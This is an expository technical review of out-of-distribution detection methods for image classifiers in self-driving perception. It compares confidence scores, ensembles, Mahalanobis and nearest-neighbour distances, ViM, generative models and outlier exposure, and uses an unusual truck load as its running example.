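A natural response is to calibrate the classifier, which means making its probabilities match how often it is right. Out of 1,000 objects that it labels with 99% confidence, about 990 should have the correct label. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in their review of earlier work, in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. A common fix is to divide all logits by a temperature, as in ODIN, but to choose the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar images.

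Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of images. If the held-out set contains no blade transports, the system could mislabel every blade transport with 99% confidence without changing the calibration result. The result would be accurate for ordinary traffic, but engineers couldn't use it to judge how reliable the system's confidence is on a blade transport.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve the ranking that detection depends on. Dividing all logits by 2 halves every object's maximum logit, so ranking objects by maximum logit gives the same order and the same AUROC. The order by MSP can change when there are more than two classes, but a temperature that suits familiar images won't necessarily move unfamiliar ones down the ranking.

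Capelli and colleagues tested how MSP responds as familiar images become gradually less familiar. They applied 13 kinds of corruption, at five levels of strength, to test images from CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. MSP stayed too high for both clean and corrupted images at every level, and they judged it unreliable for detecting corruption. High confidence would be appropriate if the classifier still got the images right, but confidence that stays high as the images get worse is of little use to engineers who want to know when conditions have changed.

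### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the object

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that choosing a different score doesn't fix the underlying problem. A classifier trained on cars and trucks learns whatever distinguishes cars from trucks, but training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from everything else. Its output can show how clearly an image fits one class rather than the other, but engineers want to know whether the image belongs to either class.

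To demonstrate this, the team trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then tested it on images of dogs. The network confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for dogs overlapped completely with those for real trucks, so no threshold could have separated them.

A network with two classes is a weak test case because it has learned very little about the world. Li and colleagues therefore also tested 14 much larger models, with ImageNet as the familiar data. For unfamiliar data they used photographs of textures, plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes that do not overlap in meaning with ImageNet's. With MSP, FPR95 averaged 66.5% across all models and datasets, so about two thirds of the unfamiliar images went unflagged. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) were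 also above 60%.

Subtle differences between classes don't explain all of these misses. On close-up photographs of striped surfaces, every output score the team tried did about as well as guessing. ImageNet has no class for stripes, but it has classes for striped things, and the networks often assigned one of those classes high confidence.

The opposite error also occurs, when a familiar image is flagged because its label is doubtful. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators had already recorded which ones. Li and colleagues tested how well these multi-label images could be separated from ImageNet-OOD and got an AUROC of only about 0.6. Since the multi-label images all come from ImageNet, flagging them is a false alarm.

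This comparison is deliberately hard because it leaves out the clear, single-object photographs that make up much of the familiar data, so the figure of 0.6 does not apply to ImageNet as a whole. But unclear or crowded scenes are common on roads. A truck half hidden behind a bus, or a large van that could pass for a small truck, can lower confidence more than a blade on a trailer does.

The output scores also give conflicting results in such cases. If a vehicle produces logits of 2, 9, 9 and −1, so that truck and bus are tied, MSP drops to 0.50 and the detector will probably raise an alarm, but the energy score is 9.69, higher than for the ordinary truck. In practice, an ambiguous view usually lowers the top logits too, and Li and colleagues found that the multi-label images were more uncertain than other familiar images across a variety of scores.

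Li and colleagues conclude that using such a classifier for OOD detection is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments fully support the narrower claim that familiar and unfamiliar objects often produce the same outputs, even with large models, and that no formula applied to those outputs can then separate them. Whether the outputs are still useful for detection depends on what other signals are available and what the alarm is for.

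### Asking several networks instead of one

Some researchers accept this criticism of single networks and try to measure a different kind of uncertainty. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that more data cannot remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited, biased or incomplete training data. The uncertainty about a truck half hidden by a bridge pier is mostly aleatoric, since the image lacks the pixels needed to identify it, while the uncertainty about a blade transport should be epistemic.

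To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers need more than one opinion. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution, from which engineers can draw as many versions of the network as they like. In both cases, the versions should agree where the training data settled the answer and may disagree elsewhere. Li and colleagues give the standard way to split the total:

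entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part, which measures disagreement between networks. Suppose an ensemble has two networks and entropy is measured in bits. For the half-hidden truck, both networks give truck 50% and bus 50%. The average prediction and each separate prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. For some strange vehicle, one network gives truck 100% and the other gives bus 100%. The average is again 50–50, with 1 bit of entropy, but the separate predictions have zero entropy, so the whole bit is disagreement. The MSP of the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases.

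Measuring disagreement within an ensemble addresses one of the two errors above, the false alarm on an ambiguous but familiar object. It still misses a novel object when the networks confidently agree. If they all correctly label the blade truck "truck" at 99%, there is no disagreement to measure.

Li and colleagues object more generally that as the amount of familiar training data grows without limit, the range of plausible weights shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. It then can't be used to detect unfamiliar objects, even though they still exist. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer with three classes (airplane, dog and truck) on features from a network trained on ImageNet. As they added training data, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

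The argument holds only if the data determine a single set of weights, which is plausible for one linear layer on fixed features. A full network has far more freedom, so two networks could agree on every ordinary truck but disagree about a blade transport, however many ordinary trucks they had trained on. The experiment may therefore overstate how quickly a full ensemble loses its signal. However, networks of the same design trained on the same images tend to learn similar shortcuts, so they may not disagree on the inputs where engineers need them to.

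Manchingal takes a much more favourable view of epistemic uncertainty. Her random-set neural network assigns belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes, so it can support "truck or bus" without dividing the support between them. She reports better OOD detection than with traditional approaches. This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, since a method can outperform others and still miss many OOD inputs. The results are also for her own method, and CIFAR-10, one of the main test sets, is a much easier test than a road scene.

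A drawback of both families is the amount of computation they need, which a car would have to repeat for every frame. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and Capelli and colleagues describe the computation needed for Bayesian estimators as prohibitive.

### What confidence scores are good for

Simple confidence scores have survived ten years of attempts to replace them. Li and colleagues themselves write that MSP tends to match the best methods, even on the more demanding benchmarks. Yang, Kim and Bahk compared 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and familiar dataset, with eight unfamiliar datasets for each. The three output scores in their study performed as follows, averaged over the five combinations:

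| Score | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC in any combination | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Energy score | 80.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Maximum logit | 81.0% | 77.2% | 66.6% |

The best existing score, which uses the network's features, averaged 83.6%, and the team's own method averaged 84.9%. Several more complex scores did worse on average than the simple ones, and two did worse than guessing on one type of network. Engineers who can't predict what their cars will encounter have good reason to prefer a score that is mediocre on every network to one that is excellent on some and useless on others.

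The FPR95 column is close to what Li and colleagues measured. Critics and defenders of confidence scores therefore largely agree on the numbers, and "competitive" mostly means that the alternatives also miss many unfamiliar images. Even the method with the lowest average FPR95 in this comparison, 58.7%, accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar on average.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores and looked for groups of top performers that were statistically indistinguishable. On convolutional networks (a long-established design for image models), the energy and maximum logit scores were consistently among the best when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, and feature-based scores became stronger as the images grew more different.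 On vision transformers, a newer design, no single family of scores led when the images were similar.

Their test favored confidence scores more than the multi-label experiment did. They compared unfamiliar images only with familiar images that the network had classified correctly, which excluded many of the ambiguous ones. They reasonably wanted to avoid rewarding a novelty detector for catching ordinary mistakes, but a detector in a car has to score ambiguous objects too.

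Confidence scores work best on those ordinary mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were the best at telling correct from incorrect labels on familiar images, on both kinds of network. Capelli and colleagues got the same result, with MSP outperforming the method they proposed. On CIFAR-100, MSP reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a convolutional network and 0.90 with a vision transformer, against 0.83 and 0.87 for their method. Only one other score, also calculated from softmax, did as well. MSP is still far from a safety guarantee. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the correct labels, it also accepted 65% of the wrong ones on the convolutional network and 57% on the vision transformer.

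For the blade truck, a confidence score is therefore more useful for catching output C, the wrong class, than for detecting novelty. If the system gives truck and bus similar probabilities and outputs "bus", a low MSP can flag the error. If it correctly labels the truck with 99% confidence, MSP will raise no alarm. That is the right result under Guérin and colleagues' definition, which counts only the model's errors. MSP can't catch output B, because "truck" is the right label for a cab.

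A detector that must respond to appearance needs information that the logits leave out. The network in Dietterich's slides calculates 384 features for each image, and with four classes the final step reduces them to four logits. Two vehicles can have identical logits and still differ widely in the 384 features.

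## Measuring distance from the training data

Feature-based scores compare an object's features with those of the training images, without using the logits. If the features lie far from anything the network produced for those images, the object is probably unfamiliar. The methods differ mainly in how they measure this distance.

### Distance relative to ordinary variation

Some features vary widely among ordinary trucks and others hardly at all, so a change that is trivial in one feature can be very odd in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each change against the usual variation. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace its use in OOD detection to a 2018 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues and describe the calculation:

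1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class c. The result is the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from each image's features and compute the covariance matrix Σ of what remains. It records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. All classes share one matrix.
3. For a new object with features z, compute the squared distance to each class mean: d²_c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)
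4. Take the smallest of these distances and put a minus sign in front, so that a high score means familiar: score = −min_c d²_c

Suppose a network computes only two features, z₁ and z₂. Among trucks, the features vary independently, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared distance from the truck mean is then z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25. A vehicle at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and a vehicle at (0, 1.5) has 2.25/0.25 = 9.

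The vehicle at (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as the one at (0, 1.5) in straight-line distance, but it is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while the other is 3. If truck features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 32% of ordinary trucks are more extreme than the vehicle at (3, 0), and only about 1% are more extreme than the one at (0, 1.5).

The covariance matrix can also reveal unusual combinations of values that are ordinary on their own. Suppose one feature rises with a trailer's length and another with its number of wheels, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because longer trailers usually have more wheels. A trailer at (1, 1), with above-average length and more wheels than average, has a squared distance of 1.05, while an equally long trailer at (1, −1), with fewer wheels than average, has a squared distance of 20. A blade trailer could well stand out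 in this way.

Sharing one covariance matrix between classes reduces the amount of data needed, since a matrix for 384 features has 73,920 separate entries to estimate. But a class with a lot of variation can make unusual inputs in another class harder to detect. If the second feature has a variance of 0.25 among trucks and 3.75 among pedestrians, and both classes have the same number of images, the shared variance is 2. The squared distance of the vehicle at (0, 1.5) then falls from 9 to 1.1.

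### Neighbours and residuals

A mean and a covariance matrix can also describe a class poorly. Suppose the trucks form two tight clusters along one feature, with rigid lorries near −3 and articulated lorries near 3. Their mean is 0, where there are no trucks. A strange vehicle at 0 would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero and would score as more familiar than any real truck.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this by keeping the training features themselves. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest one:

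score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

The vehicle at 0 is about 3 away from its nearest neighbours, much farther than a real truck would be. The choice of k matters for rare vehicles. If the training set contained three blade transports, a fourth would be scored as familiar with k = 1, but with k = 10 the score would depend on its distance to ordinary trucks.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that kNN doesn't reduce the training data to a fixed-size summary, so its memory use grows with the training set. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's approximately 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes.

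Engineers could store only a sample of the training features, but this can make detection much less accurate. In their *CORE* experiments, Yang and colleagues tested kNN on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. AUROC was 77.8% with all the training features, but 37.0% with a tenth of them and 44.8% with a hundredth, both worse than guessing. The team attributes this to hubness, an effect in spaces with many dimensions where a few points become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others.

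ViM (virtual-logit matching) instead measures how far an object's features depart from the directions in which training features normally vary. Principal component analysis finds those directions, and the method keeps the strongest ones as the columns of a matrix P. It then projects the features onto them and measures what is left over:

ẑ = PPᵀ(z − μ) + μ

residual = ‖z − ẑ‖

If we keep only the first direction in the two-feature example, the vehicle at (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the vehicle at (0, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5.

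ViM rescales the residual and appends it to the logits as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. A high softmax probability for this class is a sign that the input may be out of distribution. MSP could not distinguish the ordinary truck, with an energy score of 9.01, from the blade truck, with a score of 5.01. If their virtual logits are 4 and 6 respectively (illustrative values), the virtual class gets a probability of 0.7% for the ordinary truck and 73% for the blade truck.

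The residual also helps in the case where the blade doubled all the logits and every confidence score failed. If the logits doubled because every feature doubled, the residual would roughly double too. The virtual logit would then be 12 and the energy score 10, giving the virtual class a probability of 88%.

Yang and colleagues use a different residual. They remove only the part of the features that lies along the weight vector w of the predicted class:

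z⊥ = z − (z · w / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose the weight vector for "truck" is (1, 0, 0). An ordinary truck with features (5, 2, 0) and a strange one with features (5, 0, 2) have the same truck logit, 5, but their residuals are at right angles. Yang and colleagues average the residual directions of the training images in each class and score a new object by the cosine of the angle between its residual and that average. Across five combinations of network and dataset, this score alone had an average AUROC of 81.3%, compared with 80.6% for the energy score. The full method adds the two scores and averages 84.9%, so the residual holds information about familiarity that the energy score lacks.

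### Why the length of the feature vector matters

The Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and very poorly on others. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 networks trained on ImageNet, using five sets of unfamiliar images, and its average FPR95 ranged from 19.7% to 95.5% depending on the network.

They attribute much of this to the length of the feature vector, ‖z‖. If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian distribution with many dimensions, their lengths would hardly vary, because ‖z‖² would stay close to the sum of the variances plus ‖μ‖², where μ is the class mean. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length would be about 32, give or take 0.7. In SwinV2, a network with 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both between classes and within them.

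As a result, objects with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether they were or not. Black or single-coloured images are an extreme case, because they activate the network only weakly. Müller and Hein tested 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any detector should reject, and counted a failure if more than 10% of a set passed as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance failed on 5 sets with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third.

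Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

z′ = z / ‖z‖

Normalising feature vectors to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction matters. Engineers compute the means and covariance matrix from normalised training features and normalise each new object's features the same way. With this change, all three networks passed all 17 synthetic tests.

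The *CORE* experiments provide a separate check, since they include a normalised Mahalanobis score too:

| Score | Average FPR95, 44 networks (Müller and Hein) | Average AUROC, 5 combinations (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 79.2% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 80.6% |
| kNN | 48.9% | 72.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 83.6% |

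Normalisation helped a lot in both studies. The plain Mahalanobis distance beat the confidence scores in one study and lost to them in the other, probably because the results depend so much on the choice of networks. The kNN figure from Yang and colleagues understates how well the method can do, because on ImageNet they gave every method only 1% of the training data.

Normalisation made detection slightly worse on three of the 44 networks. Two of them were trained with augmentation and regularisation that already controlled feature lengths, so there was little to correct. Dividing by length also discards information. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that normalised features are less sensitive to changes that mainly affect magnitude. For example, if a blade made the feature vector unusually long without changing its direction, Mahalanobis++ would miss it.

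The best result in Müller and Hein's comparison, an FPR95 of 17.7%, means that more than one unfamiliar image in six went unflagged. That network and many of the other strong ones had first been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. Li and colleagues, in their critique of OOD detection, found that detection improves sharply when the earlier training included the supposedly unfamiliar images. The lowest FPR95 figures may therefore be optimistic for objects absent from all of the network's training data.

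### What the features leave out

If the blade truck and an ordinary truck have the same features, every formula gives them the same score. This could happen in a network that recognises trucks by their cabs and wheels, because training does not require it to encode the load.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a variant of their car-and-truck experiment. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of familiar images correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

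Li and colleagues designed an oracle test to find out how often features are to blame in larger networks. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, unlike a real detector, which is not trained on unfamiliar images. They then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. If even this classifier confuses the two groups, Li and colleagues call their features indistinguishable and count the shortfall from 100% AUROC as irreducible error. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals as the unfamiliar data. The oracle could not separate the groups cleanly on the harder sets.

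"Irreducible" is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, so if unfamiliar objects formed a ring around a familiar cluster, it would do no better than guessing, while a simple distance score would separate them perfectly. The test also covers only the final features, and an earlier layer may have encoded information that the last one dropped. Still, the failure of an oracle trained with the correct labels is a bad sign for a detector trained without them.

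The second part of the test concerns features that capture the difference but are mixed with many irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave the best result for the Mahalanobis distance. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, the increase closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

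Irrelevant features make an unusual object much harder to detect because they add variation to the distance. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary object from its class mean averages d, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose a blade truck is ordinary in every direction but one, where it lies three standard deviations out. That adds 8 to its squared distance on average. With 1,024 features, the standard deviation among ordinary objects is about 45, so an extra 8 is too small to notice. With 32 features that still capture the difference, the standard deviation is 8, and the truck begins to stand out.

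The best features to use depend on the kind of out-of-distribution input. The 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. An engineer who picks the features that work best for blade trailers may therefore make the detector worse at detecting deer.

Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 12 networks of increasing size, up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale image data without class labels. Even with that network, the irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%, meaning that the oracle's AUROC stayed below 95%. The best of six practical scores, including Mahalanobis, ViM and energy, did worse than the oracle on every network.

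### Neural collapse and the choice of score

Training can remove information that a detector needs. Late in training, networks tend to undergo what researchers call neural collapse, in which the features of each class contract towards the class mean, and the means spread out until they are equally long and separated by equal angles. With three classes, the means would form three arrows 120 degrees apart. The classifier's weight vectors line up with these means, so classifying an input amounts to choosing the nearest mean.

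Full collapse would make a novel appearance harder to detect. If the network maps everything it recognises as a truck to almost the same point, the blade truck may end up there too. Collapse can help detect new classes, because tight clusters leave more empty space between them where a deer's features could fall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made networks generalise worse. They also note that collapse on the training images often doesn't carry over to test images.

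A comparison of 22 scores measured how far each network had collapsed and which scores did best on it. One measure of collapse was the mismatch between class means and classifier weights, which is near zero after full collapse. This mismatch was 0.03 to 0.13 for convolutional networks trained from scratch and 0.85 to 1.27 for vision transformers fine-tuned from an existing model.

On the collapsed convolutional networks, feature-based scores that compare features with class means or measure distance to the boundaries between classes overtook energy and maximum logit as the images became less like the training data. On the vision transformers, the best scores for clearly different images were mostly residuals and reconstruction errors, which are closely related to ViM. This makes sense if the transformers retain more variation within each class, because a class mean then describes the class's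 members less well.

Mahalanobis++ beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers, but it rarely reached the top group on the small image sets in the main study. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to choose the score from the collapse measurements alone, without using any unfamiliar images from the new network. They fitted a predictor on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another, where it produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network. They measured how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. The average shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than with the strongest single score used everywhere. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because someone still has to pick the best score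 from the shortlist. With ImageNet models or fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For now, engineers can use collapse as a hint about which scores to try, but they still have to test them.

### Choosing a layer and a score

Most detectors use the features just before the logits. Yahiaoui and colleagues measured the effect of adding features from earlier layers. Their method records the lowest and highest value of each feature within clusters of training images, then counts how many of a new image's values fall outside those ranges. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, adding features from four earlier stages of the network to the final ones raised AUROC for far OOD images from 83.5% to 89.9%, but lowered it for near OOD images from 79.6% to 76.2%.

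Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures in small patches of the image. These differ between a handwritten digit and a photograph, but hardly at all between two kinds of vehicle. The blade truck consists of wheels, steel edges and painted surfaces, so its early-layer features are probably ordinary. It is unusual in the shape and arrangement of its large parts, which only later layers can capture.

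Normalised Mahalanobis distance on the final features is a sensible starting point, with maximum logit as a comparison that needs little compute. ViM is worth adding for a fine-tuned vision transformer. kNN makes sense mainly when the classes form irregular shapes in feature space and the car has enough memory for all the training features. The same scores work for an object detector, with some adjustments, because it can supply features for each box.

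Engineers should then run their own version of the oracle test. They could collect a few hundred photographs of special transports, extract the features, and train a linear classifier to separate them from ordinary trucks. They must test the classifier on new photographs, because with 384 features it could separate 200 training images perfectly even with random labels. If it fails on the new photographs, a different distance formula probably won't help, and the engineers need features from another layer or network. If it succeeds but the Mahalanobis distance does not, the features contain the difference, but other variation outweighs it in the score.

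### Modelling the images themselves

A detector can use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns from the training images how likely any given image is, p(x), and the detector flags images with a low likelihood. But Li and colleagues recount that Nalisnick and colleagues and other researchers had found by 2019 that deep generative models can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones.

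An image can have a high likelihood without resembling the training data, partly because likelihood here is a density, and density can be highest where samples almost never fall. If images have 1,000 pixels, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1, the most likely single image is uniform grey. Its log-likelihood is about 500 higher than that of a typical sample, yet almost no sample looks like it. The squared pixel values of a typical sample add up to about 1,000, so its distance from the grey image is about √1000, or 31.6.

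Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical, meaning that it lies in the region that contains most of the data. The grey image is extremely atypical in length. But Li and colleagues point out that the answer depends on what we measure. The average pixel value is close to 0 for almost every sample, so the grey image is perfectly typical by that measure. An image with every pixel equal to 1 has a typical length, exactly √1000, but its average is about 32 standard deviations too high.

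A perfect model of the familiar data is not necessarily the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x, which follows a Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar data and 2 for unfamiliar data. The model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, but its mean m is adjustable. Setting m = 0 describes the familiar data exactly, but it gives a familiar value of −2 the same likelihood as an unfamiliar value of 2, and AUROC is 85.5%. As m moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the familiar data less accurately, but it ranks lower values as more familiar than higher ones, and AUROC rises to 92.1%.

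No score can do better than that here, because the relevant quantity is the ratio of the two densities, p(x | OOD)/p(x), and its logarithm, 2x − 2, increases with x. A model of the familiar data gives only the denominator, p(x).

The absurd model does better only because we know which side the unfamiliar values lie on. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would drop to 7.9%, while the correct model's would still be 85.5%. An engineer who does not know what the car will encounter has good reason to prefer the correct model. Still, the example shows that a better fit to familiar images does not guarantee better detection.

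Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a generative model of the features, with one Gaussian per class. They took such a model for a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into plain distance. As they did this, the model fit familiar features steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. Rescaling by ordinary variation, which worked well in the two-feature example, can therefore make detection worse when unfamiliar objects differ from familiar ones in the directions in which familiar ones vary most.

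Another weakness of models of raw images is that much of what they learn is local detail. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at flagging photographs of plants and animals as out-of-distribution but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. A wind-turbine blade is a large, smooth, pale surface whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, so it might even raise the likelihood that a model assigns to the image.

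A detector can also fail because its model tracks too much detail. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that tracks breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the likelihood of a cat breed, and a detector would flag every dog. On the road, a model that tracks the lettering on trailers could lead the detector to flag trailers from any haulage company absent from the training data. The model needs a coarser description of the image that keeps only the differences we care about.

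Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues built a monitor for driving in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (2022). They trained a separate network without class labels by treating every training image as its own class, so it had to encode whatever distinguishes one road scene from another. They then scaled the features to length 1 and fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution to them, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere. A new camera image counts as novel if its features are unlikely under that distribution.

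A network trained in this way is more likely than a truck classifier to encode a strange load. Ranjbar and colleagues report that their monitor distinguished novel driving scenes from the training data of BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and that its output helped to predict how well a separate network would label the parts of each scene. But the monitor's main score covers the whole image, so an ordinary motorway scene with one strange truck in the distance could still score as familiar.

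## Training with examples of unfamiliar things

Most of the detectors described so far rely on features that the vision system already computes, so they fail if the system never learned to represent the load on a trailer. Engineers can instead change what the system learns by training it on examples of unfamiliar things as well as familiar ones.

### Equal probabilities for outliers

The best-known way to do this is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). It needs the usual labelled images and a second set of images, the outliers, that show none of the known classes. The network trains on both sets to minimise

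loss = average of −log p(y) over familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k) over outliers

where y is the correct label, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the second term.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The second term is smallest when an outlier gets the same probability, 1/K, for every class. If the engineers use the blade truck as an outlier, its earlier logits of −1, 5, 0 and −3 make the second term 4.76 before weighting, compared with 1.39 for equal probabilities. Training therefore lowers the truck logit and raises the other three. On the road, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so it needs no extra computation.

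Hendrycks and colleagues took trained classifiers and trained them for another 10 passes through the data with λ = 0.5. They then tested the classifiers on kinds of unfamiliar images that were not in the outlier set. The table gives Dietterich's measure, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection (lower is better).

| Familiar images | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
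| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The benefit can extend well beyond the kinds of outliers used in training. The house-number classifier was trained with natural photographs as outliers, but it could also flag emojis and letters from street scenes as outliers.

The choice of outliers still matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. A similar shortcut can arise when the outliers come from a different image collection. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that models tend to overfit the covariate shift between the two collections. If the engineers used press photographs of special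 transports as outliers, the network could learn to recognise press photographs, which would not help a car detect unusual trailers.

Developers would need pictures from the car's own cameras, and they would have to decide what those pictures should show. To detect new classes, they could collect pictures of deer, road rollers and horse-drawn carts. To detect unusual trailers, they could collect pictures of low-loaders carrying boats, transformers and sections of houses. A network trained on the trailer pictures might learn to treat any low trailer bed as an outlier. It would then flag an ordinary digger on a low-loader and miss a strange load on a standard trailer.

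### A class for everything else

Another option is to add a class for "none of these". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares methods for a plant disease classifier, adds a sixth output to a five-output network, trains that output on outliers, and uses its probability as the OOD score.

An extra class helps separate unfamiliar objects from ambiguous ones, whereas a network trained with outlier exposure gives both low confidence. Such a network might give a half-hidden truck 50% each for truck and bus, and a road roller 25% for each of four classes. Both have a low MSP, although only the road roller is unfamiliar. With an extra class, the half-hidden truck could still be split between truck and bus, while the road roller could get 95% for "none of these".

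However, the extra class has to cover objects that have nothing in common except that they are not in the other classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it could not accurately categorise objects closer to the known classes, such as hamsters.

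The experiment used only two kinds of outlier, far fewer than an engineer would, so it probably exaggerates the problem. The team also measured resemblance by using a language model to compare class names, which is only a rough guide to how similar the images look. But collecting more outliers helps only if they cover what the car will meet, and Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where the unfamiliar objects are different each time. If the extra class contained boats and transformers on low-loaders, the network might assign a blade transport to it because of the trailer. A truck towing a fairground ride on an ordinary trailer might resemble neither, and the network could confidently label it "truck".

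### Outliers made instead of collected

Engineers can also generate outliers, either as points in feature space or as images. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, short for virtual outlier synthesis, use points in feature space. During training, the method repeats four steps:

1. Compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix, as for the Mahalanobis distance.
2. Draw random points from each class's Gaussian and keep only the least likely ones as virtual outliers.
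3. Calculate the logits and the energy for these points and for real objects.
4. Train a small added network to separate the two groups by their energy, and add its loss to the detector's usual losses for class and box position.

The whole detector trains on the combined loss, so its features can change too. On the road, the small network's output is the OOD score.

In the earlier example, two truck features have variances of 4 and 0.25. About 1.1% of points drawn from that Gaussian have a squared distance above 9, so 10,000 draws give about 111 virtual outliers. The strange vehicle at (0, 1.5) lies exactly on this limit, and VOS would train the detector to treat anything farther out as unfamiliar. But if the Gaussian describes trucks well, about 1.1% of ordinary trucks also lie beyond it.

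VOS needs no outlier images, but its main limitation is that without them it cannot train the network on what a strange load looks like. It can only generate unusual combinations of features. If the blade truck's features are close to the truck average, no virtual outlier will be near them.

Driving videos are an easy source of real objects. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, by Du, Wang and colleagues, uses unlabelled things such as billboards, street lights and bridges. For each labelled object, the method takes candidate objects from three nearby frames, keeps those with middling energy, and averages their features, giving more weight to those that least resemble the labelled object. The average serves as an outlier. This trains the detector on ordinary roadside objects, but probably not on trailers, since annotators would have labelled any truck in the video.

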